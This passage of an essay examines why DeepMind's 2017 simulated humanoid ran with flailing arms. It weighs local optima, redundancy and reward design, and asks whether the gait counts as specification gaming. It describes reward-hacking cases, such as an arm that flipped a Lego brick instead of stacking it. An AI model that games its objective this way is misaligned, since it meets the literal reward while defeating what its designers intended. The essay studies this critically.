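The leftover habit is a plausible explanation, because calming an arm gains so little reward that a movement from early training could survive for a long time. A researcher could test this by saving copies of the policy throughout training and measuring whether the arm movement fades. The same commenter thought that human runners are trying to go as fast as possible, whereas the humanoid only has to get from A to B. This is half right, because the reward increased with speed, but only up to a cap.

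Another commenter suggested that the arms were limp and flopped as the body moved. The arms of the body that DeepMind later released would swing easily. But a limp arm wouldn't stay overhead, because gravity would bring it down. The commenter also guessed that the learning code had concentrated on the legs, since one of the other bodies had no arms. But the algorithm treated the humanoid's arm motors like any others.

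Two people blamed the lack of air resistance. The simulation probably had none, since MuJoCo leaves it out by default, but air would hardly affect the arms. An arm 60 centimetres long and 8 centimetres thick, moving through the air at 4 m/s, meets roughly half a newton of drag, or about 2 per cent of its weight. People also keep their normal arm swing when they run on a treadmill, where there is no headwind.

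One of the two thought the arms might work as whiskers or bumpers for detecting walls. The arms probably didn't work as whiskers, because Heess and colleagues put contact sensors on the feet and legs and gave the policy the height of the terrain ahead. The policy could have detected a collision from a sudden change in an arm's joint angles, but that would be an indirect way to find a wall it already had data on. An arm might still keep the torso off a wall.

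A commenter who knew about earlier simulations warned that training is very good at exploiting bugs in the physics, and gave the humanoid's strange knees as an example, saying the designers hadn't coded in knee pain. But a lack of pain is a separate problem from a physics bug. A bug makes the simulated physics wrong, while a body without pain can move in ways a person would avoid even when the physics is correct. The overextended knees in Schumacher and colleagues' models support the point about pain. Neither explanation says much about why an arm would wave in free air.

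The most detailed explanation came from someone who had simulated molecules in the late 1980s. If a simulated molecule settled into a slightly more stable shape, the program would keep refining that shape even when a very different one was better. In the same way, the humanoid could have found a way of flailing that helped a little, and further training would then have refined that way of running. This is a local optimum, which the DeepMind team also proposed as a cause of the odd gaits. Later work with repeated runs supports this explanation for shuffling and probably for hopping, but nobody has shown it for arms.

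The commenter had suggested making the program go back and deliberately try a less promising option. One reply correctly linked this to simulated annealing, which sometimes accepts a worse solution on purpose, but wrongly added "particularly stochastic gradient descent". Stochastic gradient descent, the usual way of training neural networks, doesn't deliberately accept worse solutions. It is noisy only because each update relies on a random sample of the data.

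Another reply said that DeepMind's method looked ahead in simulation before each decision, and that training many models in parallel helped it avoid local optima. Heess and colleagues' policy responds to the current sensor readings without looking ahead, and the algorithm estimates future reward only to decide how to update the policy. The parallel machines collected experience for one shared policy and averaged their updates, which sped up training but didn't try out different gaits.

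Nobody in the thread explicitly gave the DeepMind team's other explanation, redundancy. The closest was a remark that really silly walks become possible if wasted energy doesn't matter. Redundancy means that the flailing has no purpose and hardly affects the score. Perhaps this explanation is less intuitive because it disappoints people who asked what the flailing was for.

### What people thought the reward had done

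Some viewers said the designers forgot to include tiredness, an explanation that places the fault in the reward and suggests a fix. A Hacker News commenter extended this in 2018, writing that designing the reward function is the hard part and that people have much of theirs built in, such as pain and sadness. This was the most useful explanation because researchers could test it, though the results were mixed. Yu, Turk and Liu's humanoid relaxed its arms after training that included a heavy effort penalty, but the penalty alone tended to produce a body that stood still.

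In another 2017 comment on Hacker News, a user pointed to a smoother-looking video from 2013 and attributed the smoothness to its simulated muscles and nerves. Muscles alone don't seem to be enough for humanlike movement, since Schumacher and colleagues' muscle-driven models moved least like people when rewarded only for speed.

Other people thought of a machine that follows its instructions too literally. One MetaFilter comment called the Sorcerer's Apprentice, in which an enchanted broom goes on fetching water until the house floods, the perfect metaphor for our future with AI. Hackaday's *The Naughty AIs That Gamed the System* (2018), which is about other systems, compares them to a devious child who goes to bed as told but doesn't sleep. The comparison is misleading because the child knows what the parent meant. DeepMind's learning algorithm had no information about what its designers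 wanted apart from the reward, so it couldn't have deliberately disregarded their wishes.

Engadget instead treated the movements as creative, writing that the most efficient solution often doesn't look natural and that robots need not restrict themselves to human-like movement. This can be true, as when the simulated humanoid that rolled up a staircase earned more reward than the one that climbed it in a human-like way. But viewers couldn't tell from the video whether the flailing gaits were efficient, and some of DeepMind's runs had ended with lower scores than others.

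The articles that present the AI as a threat say the least about the reward. Tracy, in *Google DeepMind's terrifying AI learned how to walk on its own*, mentions "simple reward signals" and says the AI learns to keep moving "without being terminated". Termination here means the end of an episode, but under that headline it sounds like killing. Open Culture uses the video to warn about jobs. AI may well take jobs, but a policy that can only cross obstacle courses is poor evidence for that.

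### From jokes to expert writing

*Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Work Yet* (Irpan, 2018), a widely read criticism of the field, used the obstacle-course paper to show how much computing such training needs. The policies trained for over 100 hours on 64 workers, which is over 6,400 processor hours if each worker is one processor, as Irpan assumes. Irpan, who was working on robotics at Google, also called the results "super cool" and was surprised that reinforcement learning could produce these running gaits at all.

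Irpan's essay discusses badly designed rewards at length but doesn't mention the humanoid there. One example is a robot arm that DeepMind researchers trained to stack Lego bricks. Part of the reward depended on the height of the red brick's underside, and the arm learned to flip the brick over instead of lifting it. Irpan uses the term "reward hacking" only for clever solutions that earn more reward than the intended one, and calls it "the exception", saying that poor local optima are much more common.

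Irpan's main example is HalfCheetah, a two-legged simulated robot that can only move in a vertical plane. In one run it learned to travel on its back. Irpan guesses that it first learned to fall forwards, which earned more reward than standing still, and then to do a backflip with one strong push, which earned a bit more. Once it reliably ended up on its back, learning to wriggle forwards from there was easier than learning to get up and run. The MetaFilter explanation of the flailing arms has the same structure, although a humanoid with its arms in the air, unlike a robot on its back, may be running as well as any other.

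Irpan bases the claim that hacking is rare on experience and doesn't offer a count. But one of the essay's examples shows that training can fail even when the reward is fine. The task was to balance a pendulum upright using a single motor, with a reward that rose steadily as the pendulum neared vertical. Three of ten runs failed, though the runs differed only in their random seeds.

Irpan also imagines deep reinforcement learning as a demon that deliberately misinterprets the reward and looks for the "laziest possible local optima". Irpan admits this is a bit ridiculous but finds it productive, and it probably is for an engineer checking a reward for loopholes. As an explanation, though, it blurs the distinction the essay has just drawn between misinterpreting a reward and getting stuck in a local optimum.

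### Is it specification gaming?

DeepMind researcher Victoria Krakovna began collecting examples of AI systems that satisfy an objective in unintended ways. Her 2018 post *Specification gaming examples in AI* calls the category somewhat vague, but says it refers particularly to "clearly hacks, not just suboptimal solutions". *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defines the term as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome.

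DeepMind's humanoid appears in neither the 2020 essay nor a 2024 copy of the list, *Specification Gaming Examples*, which has 62 entries. This isn't strong evidence that experts rejected it, since the list depends partly on what people submit. Odd gaits aren't excluded in principle, because the list has a quite similar entry from a 2017 competition. In that entry, a simulated body with muscles learned to hop, dive and make "pigeon jumps", which the list describes as unusual gaits that increased its reward.

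The DeepMind team's own words support calling the humanoid's flailing specification gaming. Heess and colleagues wrote of the humanoid exploiting redundancies in the task specification, and they found some of the gaits visually unsatisfactory. In a blog post accompanying the research, DeepMind (2017) said its three new papers sought "flexible and natural behaviours". If natural movement was part of the intended outcome, a humanoid that runs with its arms overhead earns its reward without moving as the team intended.

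The argument against calling this gaming is that the humanoid did its task, which was to move forward without falling. The statement about natural behaviour covered the obstacle-course paper and two others, which used recordings of people. In the obstacle-course paper, the researchers wanted to know what a simple reward could produce, and they chose not to adjust it to get a particular style. Even if they disliked how the humanoid moved, that would not make it gaming, because they had not asked for anything else.

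The word "exploit" also implies that the odd movements earn extra reward. The Lego arm gained reward by flipping the brick without stacking it. But when redundancy lets two arm movements earn the same reward, a humanoid gains nothing by making the stranger one, so it doesn't meet Irpan's definition of reward hacking. If training got stuck in a local optimum, the gait is a suboptimal solution, which Krakovna distinguishes from hacks in her post. And if the arms help the humanoid balance, they earn extra reward by doing something useful.

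I think the label fits the arms poorly, and that "underspecified" describes the reward better. The label fits Escontrela and colleagues' foot-vibrating robot much more easily, because they needed a gait that would work on a physical robot and the reward for speed didn't require one.

Whether the same gait counts as gaming the specification can depend on its purpose. An animator who used DeepMind's 2017 reward formula to train a believable runner could fairly say that flailing satisfied the specification but defeated its point. DeepMind later judged the movements by whether they would be practical for robots, which the original reward had not been written to ensure. Krakovna and colleagues allow for such cases by placing desirable and undesirable surprises on a spectrum, with no objective way to tell them apart.

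The label matters because it suggests what to fix. According to Krakovna and colleagues, specification gaming comes from the specification, not from a flaw in the learning algorithm, and a better algorithm may make it worse by finding loopholes that a weaker one would miss. By contrast, an algorithm that searches better should escape local optima more often. If the arms don't affect the score, a better algorithm is unlikely to make them calmer or wilder, and anyone who wants them down will have to change the reward to encourage that.
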